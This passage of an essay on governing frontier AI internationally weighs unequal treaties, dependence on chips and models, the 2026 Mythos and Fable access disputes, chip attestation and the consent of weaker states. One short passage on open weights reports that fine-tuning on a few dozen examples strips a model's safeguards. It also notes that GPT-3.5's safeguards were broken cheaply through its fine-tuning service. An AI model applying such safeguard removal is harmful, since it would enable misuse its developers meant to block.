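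Some Americans distrusted the plan for a different reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. This is a reason to let someone who does not profit from the current order set the pace, but it does not make the danger less real.

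Amodei kept both aims in a second essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and described the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause because he thought authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the United States was far enough ahead to take precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was less confident, and argued that making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. If so, a slowdown needs China's agreement, which is harder to get under an arrangement designed to keep China behind.

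A country can also keep its lead under a limit on how capable models can be. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. Even if both countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could run more copies of them, as researchers, workers or soldiers. Parrack uses this point to reassure Americans who fear that they would lose their position by slowing down, but it also implies that a limit on models would not make countries equal.

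### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is strongest for physical inputs. Both need large, expensive plants and an input that is hard to make. The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment, and governments could plausibly control it. The argument about neighbours also applies to AI, since India has more reason to accept limits on AI for cyberattacks if Pakistan accepts them too.

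A country would lose far more by renouncing frontier AI than by renouncing nuclear weapons. Sweden abandoned its weapons plans but kept its reactors, so its hospitals and factories lost nothing. A country that renounced frontier AI would lose systems that design medicines, write software and find flaws in its computer networks. The NPT could offer members without nuclear weapons a civilian nuclear industry as compensation because engineers can largely separate a power reactor from a weapon. But a single AI model may do both civilian and weapons work, depending on the user's request.

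Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied by anyone once a company publishes it, and no inspector can collect the copies. Developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, which American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing in September 2026. A two-tier regime therefore could not fully confine advanced AI to its top tier. This would partly protect smaller states from being cut off, since nobody could take back a model already on their machines. It would also give people outside the treaty the dangerous abilities the regime was meant to contain.

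A computing threshold is only an approximate measure of danger and goes out of date, whereas a nuclear explosion has a fixed date and 8 kilograms of plutonium can be weighed. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering equally dangerous models, and it would soon reach universities and small companies in poorer countries. Belfield expects it to rise instead, so that only a few frontier systems face scrutiny. Whoever moved the threshold would decide which countries carry the burden, a power no one had under the NPT once its text was final.

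The politics of an AI treaty would also differ from those of the NPT. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from joining them. The superpowers gave upper-class status to every country that then had the bomb, including China, which did not take part in the talks and joined the treaty only in 1992. An AI treaty combined with chip controls on China would put the second most capable country in the lower class, a position few great powers have ever accepted voluntarily.

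### When unequal danger justifies unequal duties

Unequal duties can be fair. A country without frontier data centres does not need inspectors for them, and airlines reasonably face more safety checks than cyclists. Four questions help distinguish reasonable differences from privilege.

- Do the heavier duties fall on those who create more danger?
- Is each lower-tier country better off, in its own judgement, than it would be without the treaty?
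- Can a country change class through its conduct, in either direction?
- Does somebody outside the upper tier judge who belongs there?

The NPT does well on the second question and badly on the others. Its defenders can say that a new arsenal adds danger even if the existing ones are larger. That justifies banning new arsenals, but not inspecting Uruguay's laboratories more closely than American nuclear weapons plants.

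Belfield's agreement could pass all four tests if its inspectors treated the exporting countries' companies like any others. Scher and colleagues' ban would pass the first test because it would bind everyone to the same ceiling, but two governments would do most of the judging.

Amodei's plan has a mixed result on the first question. In the United States, it puts the heaviest duties on the leading laboratories, and rightly, because the attack that prompted the essay began at an American company and Amodei reports milder incidents at Anthropic. Abroad, it restricts China because of its form of government, not because its models have caused more harm. That may be a sound reason, since a dictatorship with the most powerful AI could threaten its own citizens and its neighbours, and Taiwan would consider that danger real. But governments disagree about which great power they fear most, and a treaty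 that let only one of those powers make that judgment would fail the fourth question.

### Making the upper tier temporary

Two other treaties started with unequal classes of members and handled them better. When the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, some members had large stockpiles and most had none. The convention required the owners to destroy their stockpiles under inspection within ten years, with a possible extension of five. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both late. Chemical weapons mattered less to either country's defence than nuclear ones, which made the promise easier to keep.

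The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave poorer countries lighter duties. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could start cutting ten years later than other members, and a fund that richer members set up in 1990 helped pay for the change. The treaty defined the classes by measured use and set an end date for the advantage from the start.

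An AI treaty could borrow from both. It might let existing developers run models above the limit for five years under full inspection, then apply the same rule to everyone. Countries with little computing power might get financial help and more time to set up licensing. Each step would need a number or date that inspectors could check.

The 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows why an AI treaty should have permanent limits but exemptions that expire. The states without nuclear weapons could threaten to let the NPT lapse, but a lapse would have freed their neighbours to build bombs, hurting them more than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

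## Control of chips, models and inspections

Even if an AI agency gave every member one vote and identical duties, most members would still depend on a few countries for the technology. If they voted 150 to 2 that Kenya should have the best available model, a company in California would still have to run it for Kenyan users, and the US government would have to allow it.

### From the chip factory to the latest update

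A hospital in Nairobi might use an American model to help read scans. Somebody must make the chips, house them in a data centre, train the model and store its weights (the file of numbers that training produces), answer the hospital's requests over the internet, and update the model. Different governments and companies can interrupt each step, some within hours and others only over years.

| Step | Who can cut Kenya off | How fast | Substitute |
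|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea | Over years, since chips already delivered keep working | Older chips or Chinese ones |
| Data centres | The government on whose soil they stand, or the United States through chip licences | Days for a closure, months for a licence rule | Rented capacity in another country |
| Model weights | The developer or its government, by not publishing them | Only before publication, since nobody can recall a copy | Another developer's published model |
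| Access through a provider | The developer or its government | Hours | A rival provider's model |
| Updates | The developer | At once, though the harm builds up over months | Improvements by local engineers |

American law covers more of these steps than the factories' locations suggest. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that US export controls apply to advanced chips worldwide, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington can therefore decide where a Taiwanese factory may send such chips. It can also give American buyers priority. A January 2026 US rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets sellers ship certain chips to China only if this takes no factory capacity away from American users and shipments to China do not exceed half of those to American customers.

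Few countries could run the hospital's model within their own borders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud centres in 39 countries. The centres offered the chips that AI needs in only 30 of those countries. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

Updates matter most where opponents keep improving too. Anthropic's Mythos models, which specialise in computer security and biology, went from a first preview in April 2026 to version 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the new version scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3 percent for the previous version. A country that kept the older version would soon miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker could find.

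### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld that first preview, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to about fifty organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. By early June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

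Other governments soon wanted access to Mythos for their own banks and companies. Computer Weekly reported that British banks got access at the end of April. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) reported that euro-area finance ministers were still asking in early May, when European companies had no access and could not judge what the model might do to them. Yellow, a less established outlet, reported in *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days* that the White House had blocked a plan to add about seventy organisations. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, from more than fifteen countries.

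Countries without access gained something from the programme, because many of the partners maintain software used worldwide. A bank in Bolivia is safer once it installs their fixes. But nobody used Mythos to check the bank's own programs, and a published fix can show attackers the weakness in computers that have not installed it. The International Monetary Fund warned in May that emerging and developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed" (Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*, 2026). Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that richer countries had to find a way to help the developing world defend itself, and that no world cybersecurity organisation exists (The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

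Anthropic had good reason to limit the release of Mythos, since selling it to everyone would have given it to criminals too. The limit also took nothing from Bolivia, which had never had the model. But the company decided whose systems would get help first without any international oversight, as a commentary in UN Today points out, and Bolivia had nowhere to argue that its banks should get help sooner.

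### The June cut-off

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to models that people abroad were already using. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards against misuse, to the public, and the more capable Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both for every customer, including Americans.

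According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration, which uncovered a few minor flaws that other public models could also find, and did not think this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

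Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but this did not protect Britain's access. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. According to Techzine, some Glasswing partners could still use the older Mythos Preview.

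The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). It was unclear what Anthropic had changed, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. Mythos 5 returned first to some American organisations.

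The harm was limited because the controls lasted eighteen days and customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. But the episode fails even the easier test, Lovett's, since no public rule set out what would end foreign users' access or restore it. The United States had once written such a rule. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), controlled the weights of some advanced models. The bureau announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights.

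The government may have had a sound reason that it could not publish, for instance because describing the weakness would have helped attackers. Such secrecy is easier to accept if somebody outside the government can check the reason, but nobody in London was able to.

### The November rule on rented chips

The American rule of 19 November 2026 on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is at least public. BIS (2026) presented it as closing a loophole in the existing chip controls. Suppliers of advanced chips now need an American licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

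The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, worth about $24 million at 2025 prices. Linked data centres count as one. The rule still applies after a chip is sold. A Malaysian operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company may need a licence for the change of use.

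A second part of the rule requires licences for shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company can qualify for an exemption. The rule therefore creates two classes of customer without any treaty, since an American cloud company near Kuala Lumpur may avoid the licence requirement that its Malaysian competitor has to meet.

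Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold had ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public could comment until 19 January, but the rule was already in force.

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, told its data centre operators to comply with the US AI chip rules (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was talking to Washington and wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The rules could end the region's data centre boom (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO, where their votes count as much as China's, but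 those votes cannot get them a licence from Washington.

The United States did have evidence of smuggling. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a network in 2025 that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Investigators in Singapore and the United States were also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of sending chips on to China. This evidence justifies checks on suspicious buyers, but it is a weaker reason for requiring a Brazilian university to get a licence while exempting an American company in the same city.

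### Inspections with somebody else's instruments

An international agency could decide who was breaking the rules, instead of leaving that to American officials. But it would need evidence, and the strongest states have the best satellites, the most spies and the companies that design the chips. A country can't easily clear or punish its own companies if the state accusing them holds the evidence. Ng reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its chip investigations, despite repeated requests.

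Inspectors can challenge a powerful state's evidence if they can examine it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts found that the documents were forged and told the Security Council on 7 March. The United States invaded anyway, but other governments could base their own decisions on an independent finding.

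Evidence from inside a chip would be harder to examine than a letter. Gomes recommends chip-level attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of the work it has done. A typical design would have three steps.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip.
2. A protected part of the chip records what is running, such as how much computation a training run has used.
3. The chip signs the record with its key, and an inspector checks the signature without seeing the model itself.

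This could spare countries more intrusive inspections. But anyone with copies of the keys could sign false records for their own chips. If Americans held copies, Kenya could not be sure that a clean report from a data centre in Texas was true. It also could not easily tell whether its own chips were reporting their location or would shut down on command. Even China has had such doubts. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip, but Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

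Al Ramiah and colleagues compare compute controls to taxation, where a law sets the rate, employers withhold the tax, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. Under their plan, licences and limits in the chips would serve the same purpose as withholding, and inspectors would review usage logs later. If the same country designed the limits and the logs, it would in effect audit itself.

Arms control offers two ways to share this power. The organisation that watches for nuclear tests has monitoring stations around the world and gives its data to every member that wants it, so a small state can analyse an explosion for itself. From 2007, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, worked with Britain on equipment that could confirm the presence of a warhead without revealing its design. An AI agency could similarly let members help design the monitoring hardware, then pick finished devices at random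 and take them apart. Most small states could not examine a modern chip alone, so they would need a shared laboratory. Random checks also would not show whether anyone had kept copies of the keys.

### Promised access and shared benefits

The simplest remedy for dependence is to promise smaller states benefits such as a fixed amount of access to the best models, a share of the profits or help with training engineers. Such promises are weak because whoever makes them usually keeps control of what was promised.

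COVAX, a scheme to supply poorer countries with Covid-19 vaccines, relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back most exports, and deliveries to other countries stalled for months. It did so because its own people needed the doses, not out of hostility. A government whose hospitals and army depended on scarce computing power might likewise withhold it from other countries.

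Some benefits are harder to take back than others. A provider can end access to a model in an afternoon, and a donor can skip next year's payment, but the donor cannot easily recover last year's payment and nobody can withdraw an engineer's training. Smaller states might therefore do better to accept a somewhat smaller benefit that they can keep. Anthropic has said it intends to extend Glasswing to more countries, which is welcome, but the statement includes no number or date that Bolivia could cite.

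### Data centres in more countries

Another remedy is to spread computing power across several countries, so that no single government can switch it all off. Host countries also gain some leverage over the companies that use their data centres. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

However, renting computing capacity in several countries offers little protection if all of it depends on one government. Suppose a country rents capacity in three others, and each has a one in ten chance of cutting it off in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a thousand. But if all three rely on a model that Washington can withdraw, and the chance of that is also one in ten, the risk of losing everything is about 10 percent.

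The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) similarly finds that data centres on French soil may help in negotiations with the United States but would not stop it from cutting off American services. It also warns that new centres will do little for independence if most of their capacity goes to American technology companies. Most countries would still not host a large data centre. If Kenya had the only one in East Africa, Uganda would depend on Kenya as well as the United States.

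### Models that a country can keep

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come closest to giving a country real independence. Nobody can take back its copy, and its engineers can adapt the model to local languages. Gomes argues that using such models is one of the main ways for poorer countries to build AI capacity, since they cannot train large models but can run smaller ones on ordinary servers. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, a leading system of 2022, also fell more than 280-fold in two years.

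Open models trail the frontier by a few months. That lag hardly matters for translating textbooks, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against an attacker with a newer model. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Some of them might release those models openly, but they have no obligation to, and those that do may still keep later models private.

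Open weights also make misuse harder to control. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness, and cites researchers who broke GPT-3.5's safeguards through OpenAI's service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes is right about how easy the attack is, but OpenAI can respond by closing the attacker's account and repairing its model, which isn't possible once a copy is on a criminal's computer.

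Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, people could remove those safeguards and have something close to Mythos. The abilities that a small state most needs for its own defence are therefore among the most dangerous to publish.

Gomes proposes reducing the danger by building checks into the chips that run open models, with oversight from an institution similar to the IAEA. This might prevent much of the misuse, but the country would then depend on whoever approved the models.

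### Turning a favour into a right

Indonesia once got promises of vaccine access written into contracts because it had something others needed. In 2007 it stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 governments agreed on a new system, in which vaccine makers that receive virus samples through the World Health Organization's network sign contracts promising a share of what they produce in a future flu pandemic. No such pandemic has tested the contracts yet, and a government could still ban exports.

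For AI, the country that hosts the developer would have to promise by treaty to let the developer keep serving foreign customers, and write that promise into its own law so that officials could not override it with a letter. A contract with the developer would not be enough, because Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers in June but had to obey its government. The treaty would also have to state how much access each country gets, at what price and for how long.

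As an exception to this right, a host should be able to stop a model the same day if it turns out to help people build biological weapons. But the treaty could make an emergency stop lapse after two weeks unless independent experts with access to the secret evidence confirmed the danger. It could also make the stop apply to the host's own citizens, since a model that is too dangerous for a clinic in Accra is probably too dangerous for one in Ohio. The June order also cut off American customers, which may be one reason it ended quickly. In ordinary disputes, such as over an unpaid bill, the host should have to give enough notice for a hospital to change suppliers.

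If a host broke even a well-written treaty, the Nairobi hospital would need a substitute outside the host's control to keep running. Trustees in several countries could hold encrypted copies of a model, along with the chips to run it, and divide the key so that any three of five could unlock it. They would unlock it only if the host cut off access without the experts' approval. Each copy would be another target for thieves, so developers would resist storing their newest models this way. They would have less reason to object to storing a model from six or twelve months earlier, which rivals might already have matched and which could still read the hospital's scans.

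## Whether consent makes an unequal treaty legitimate

Defenders of an unequal AI treaty answer complaints about votes, duties and chips by saying that no country has to sign. They argue that a government that does sign has compared the terms with its alternatives and decided that it is better off inside. If Ghana takes a small share in Forethought's AGI project because it wants the models and the trade, outsiders who call the result domination seem to be overruling Ghana's judgement. Dismissing its consent might also harm Ghana, because nobody would offer terms to a country whose signature did not count.

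Under international law, a state's obligations rest mainly on its own agreement, apart from custom and a few rules that no treaty may override. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a democratic reason for requiring consent. He argues that states are still the only large institutions that ordinary people can hold directly to account, so people have some say in a treaty if it needs their government's consent. Consent also creates new duties. Once Ghana has promised to admit inspectors, it has a duty to admit them, even if it now thinks the promise was a mistake.

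### From Nanking to the Vienna Convention

In August 1842, after British warships had fought their way up the Yangtze to Nanking, Chinese officials signed a treaty aboard one of them. The war had begun over China's destruction of British merchants' opium. China ceded the island of Hong Kong, opened five ports to British traders and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. A supplementary treaty the next year put Britons in China under British law instead of Chinese, and promised Britain any privilege that China later gave another country. The United States and France soon obtained similar treaties, so any concession to one power extended to all three. China received no matching rights in Britain or France. It did not recover full jurisdiction over British and American residents until 1943, or Hong Kong until 1997.

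Lawyers of the time thought these "unequal treaties" were binding. In their view, a threat against an envoy personally made his signature void, but a threat against his country did not. A practical argument for this rule was that a victor who could not rely on a forced peace would have less reason to stop fighting.

A treaty is now void under Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The convention was adopted by a UN conference, has been in force since 1980, and has 118 parties. According to Just Security, Article 52 reflects customary law, so it also covers states that never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

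Nineteen states, nearly all from Africa, Asia and Latin America, wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. Many had recently been colonies, and they expected powerful countries to coerce them with loans and trade instead of gunboats. Western governments replied that the idea was too vague and would let states escape treaties they regretted. The nineteen withdrew their amendment in return for a separate, nonbinding *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. In it, the conference condemned such pressure and affirmed that states must have "complete freedom" in concluding treaties.

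The Western governments had a point, because nearly every bargain involves some economic pressure. If refusing to trade counted as coercion, few trade treaties would survive. But the rule they defended allows a lot of pressure that falls short of force but still prevents a free choice, and governments have continued to use it. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) compares recent coercive trade agreements with the nineteenth-century treaties, and finds them unequal both in the duties they impose and in who can still bring a legal complaint.

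Article 52 would allow most of the pressure in the AI proposals. Scher and colleagues' coalition could refuse chips to a country until it signed, and the signature would be valid. But a country that signed because other governments threatened to bomb its data centres could argue that the treaty was void, unless the Security Council had authorised the threat. The 2026 successor to MAGIC comes close to such a threat, since willing states would announce when they might intervene, partly to press reluctant countries into joining.

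The case is harder when the danger comes from somebody else. An article in Just Security discusses whether a minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine could fall under Article 52 because Ukraine's weak position resulted from Russia's unlawful use of force. A small country might similarly join an American AI project because it feared Chinese cyberattacks. The United States would not have threatened it, but could still demand a great deal in return for protection.

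### Signing freely and losing

A club can also put a country under pressure without threatening it. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber, in *Globalization and Political Conflict* (2001), describes states that would gain from an open trading system even if they were its only members, and so can go ahead without the others. Once they do, everyone else must choose between joining on terms they dislike and accepting the disadvantages of exclusion. Many would prefer to go back to how things were, but the founders have removed that option. Gruber calls the founders' ability to do this "go-it-alone power".

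Gruber's main example is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada had made a trade agreement in 1988, which threatened to draw investment away from Mexico. When Mexico then sought a deal with the United States, Canada risked losing its new advantage if it stayed out of the talks. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments joined an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked", although nobody had bullied them. *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Richard Rosecrance's review of Gruber's later book, praised this insight into why states join institutions but rejected Gruber's explanation of why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous.

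Suppose a small country's position is worth 10 before anybody founds an AI pact. If other countries form the pact without it, it loses access to chips and markets, and its position falls to 4. If it joins, its position is worth 6. It will sign without anyone threatening it, since 6 is better than 4, but it will still be 4 points worse off than if the pact had never existed.

Now change only the first number. Suppose uncontrolled AI endangers everyone so badly that the country's position without a pact is worth 3.

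| | No pact | Others form it, country stays out | Country joins | Gain from signing | Gain from the pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairly safe | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| AI endangers everyone | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

In both rows, the country signs because it prefers 6 to 4. In the second row, however, signing makes it twice as well off as it would have been without the pact, and it would have gained a little even by staying out, because the pact makes everyone safer. To judge whether the pact wronged the country, we also need to know the first number, which we cannot infer from its consent.

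The first number has to be the value of the country's future position without a pact. Its position may once have been worth 10, but if an AI race was about to destroy that position anyway, the founders did not take it away. Much therefore depends on how likely disaster is. Suppose the country's position without a pact is worth 10 if AI stays under control and 0 if it does not, and that the probability of losing control is *p*. The expected value is 10 × (1 − *p*), which equals 3 when *p* is 70 percent. If the 6 already allows for whatever danger remains under the pact, the country gains from the pact only when *p* is above 40 percent. A government that puts the danger at 10 percent will conclude that the pact left it 3 points worse off, while one that agrees with Scher and colleagues will conclude that the pact saved it from a worse outcome. Smaller states therefore need an estimate of the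 danger from somebody other than the founders, and the UN's Scientific Panel is the obvious source.

The founders of an international AI project would probably have go-it-alone power. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would benefit from AGI whether or not Ghana joined, and their hold on the chip industry would leave Ghana worse off outside the project. A treaty that only restricts AI gives its founders less of this power. The United States and China would gain little by stopping their own laboratories if French or Japanese ones carried on, so France and Japan could ask for something in return for signing. Ghana has no laboratory to stop, and could ask for much less under either design.

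Founders can also deliberately worsen a country's position outside the pact. If sanctions cut the value of that position from 4 to 1, the country would accept membership worth only 2, less than the 3 it would have had with no pact. A pact that could have helped everyone would then become a way to extract concessions from the weak. To prevent this, penalties should fall on countries that train dangerous models, not on those that merely decline to join. Forethought's terms for non-members in good standing partly achieve this.

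### Bargaining as equals

A country that gains from a pact may still have reason to object to its terms. For example, the founders might have been able to offer it a benefit of 8 instead of 6 while giving up little themselves. Christiano compares this to a rescuer who could easily save a drowning swimmer but first demands a very high price. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning, but the rescuer has taken unfair advantage of him, so his promise to pay creates little obligation.

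Christiano therefore asks for more than the absence of force and fraud. The parties must negotiate as equals, without pressure from large differences in economic and military power. For him, equality means that power is in proportion to what each side has at stake. A larger population usually has more at stake, so Uruguay need not have as much power as India. Wealth should not count by itself, because a small sum can decide whether a poor country can send all its children to primary school.

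In real negotiations, the party with less at stake usually gets better terms because it can more easily walk away. Christiano traces this puzzle to Marx, who saw that a worker needs a job far more urgently than an employer needs any one worker. Likewise, Kenya may need an American model to protect its banks, while the American developer would lose little if its Kenyan customers left.

The founding of the World Trade Organization shows how badly consent to an unequal treaty can turn out. Two large economies left the old agreement, and other countries lost the benefits they had received from those economies under it. Christiano adds that poor countries also had less information. Rich countries sent teams of lawyers and economists, while many poor ones could afford one representative or none and did not realise how weak the promised limits on farm subsidies were. In an AI treaty, a clause about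 how chips sign their usage records might determine whether a foreign company could shut down a national data centre, and a foreign ministry without engineers could easily miss this.

Christiano admits that his principles are abstract and that he has no full set of rules for applying them. International bodies cannot redistribute wealth among states before talks begin, the way a state can among its citizens. He would also accept some extra inequality if it helped the world make good decisions quickly. The standard is still useful for comparing negotiations. Founders who paid for independent advisers and circulated drafts a year ahead would come closer to meeting it than founders who presented a finished text.

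He also limits the right to refuse. States have a duty to cooperate on morally mandatory aims, including international security and avoiding environmental catastrophe. A state that rejects a treaty needed for such an aim owes the others an adequate explanation. It can argue in good faith that the treaty will not work, that another would be better, or that the treaty would place a crushing or severely unfair burden on it. It may not free-ride on the efforts of others or go against the vast majority of scientific opinion. If it has no acceptable reason, the others may pressure it and in some cases even coerce it.

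Preventing an AI catastrophe would surely be one of these aims. But experts disagree far more about the danger from AI than about whether people are warming the planet, so a government that rejected a strict ban would more often have an adequate explanation. Who judges that explanation matters a great deal, because if the coalition that wanted the government to sign could also dismiss its reasons for refusing, the duty to explain would become another means of pressure.

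### Governments that do not represent their people

Christiano has in mind consent from governments that represent their people, but many governments do not. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that state consent cannot make an institution legitimate when the consenting governments systematically violate their citizens' rights. Such governments have no legitimacy to pass on. If a military junta joined an AI project in exchange for software that helped its police find dissidents, its signature would not be evidence that the population had accepted the project.

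Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, doubt that even a democracy's consent counts for much when the country is weak. A country that would suffer serious costs by staying out of the WTO hardly joins voluntarily. Even in a strong democracy, voters have little influence over what officials do in their name, and an international body puts more officials between voters and decisions. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights is normally necessary for an institution to be legitimate, but never sufficient. They also warn that relying on this consent may favour the rich, because democracies tend to be wealthier than other states and answer to their own citizens rather than to foreigners.

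Buchanan and Keohane argue against requiring every state's consent, however bad its government, because this would give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. The requirement can be defended as protecting weak countries from strong ones, but they reply that weak states form the majority in international bodies and have more to fear from what great powers do outside those bodies than inside them. Their argument is convincing for an agency like the IAEA, where a majority of members can outvote the powerful, but much less so for a project that owns the best AI. The founders would hold most of the votes, and the project would itself create the power that outsiders had reason to fear.

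A bad government's consent is worthless, but that doesn't free others to do as they like with its country. On Gädeke's view, the people still have a claim against outside domination, even if nobody speaks for them. A treaty could respect that claim by applying the limits to the junta and sharing the safety information with it, but withholding the surveillance software, and by letting a later elected government reconsider everything the junta signed.

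### Powers that grow after the signature

Even a free and representative government can consent only to what it can roughly foresee. Most of today's UN members joined after 1945 and had to accept the Charter as it stood. They agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but few can have expected it to require every country to pass particular criminal laws, as it did in 2004. The legal argument that they consented in advance is sound, but that consent is weak evidence that they agreed to the Council using its power this way.

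An AI agency's powers could change faster. Suppose Kenya signs a treaty under which inspectors visit any site that trains models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Kenya has no such site. Three years later the council lowers the threshold a hundredfold, and inspectors arrive at a university in Nairobi. Better training methods may well justify the new limit, but Kenya agreed to inspections when they applied only to other countries. A project that builds AI can gain power without any change in the rules. Members might sign when its best model is a good programmer, and ten years later the project might be able to disable any power grid in the world.

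The IAEA's protocol on undeclared sites is a better precedent, because it bound only countries that separately accepted it. An AI treaty could likewise list the agency's powers and require fresh consent for any addition. Technical thresholds would have to change faster than that, but the treaty could set a range within which the agency might adjust them. Buchanan and Keohane also mention that members could reaffirm the whole treaty at intervals. If members had to decide every five years whether to continue, the founders would have to keep persuading the others.

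### North Korea and the right to leave

A right to withdraw makes consent continuing, because a member that could leave but stays has in some sense agreed again. How much that consent means depends on how the member would fare outside. In the earlier example, membership was worth 6 and exclusion 4. If, after ten years, the country's hospitals and ministries run on the project's models and its engineers have moved abroad, exclusion may be worth only 1. The founders could then cut the value of membership from 6 to 2 and the country would still stay. The right to leave WAICO is worth more than the right to leave such a project, because WAICO's members can keep working with other suppliers while they belong.

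The best-known exit clause in arms control is Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and state what the events are. Christiano cites nuclear non-proliferation treaties as examples of treaties that states may leave only for a very good reason, but under Article X the departing state decides for itself whether its reason is good enough.

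North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, the IAEA asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared the suspension over and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on it until that year, and the treaty's other members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid.

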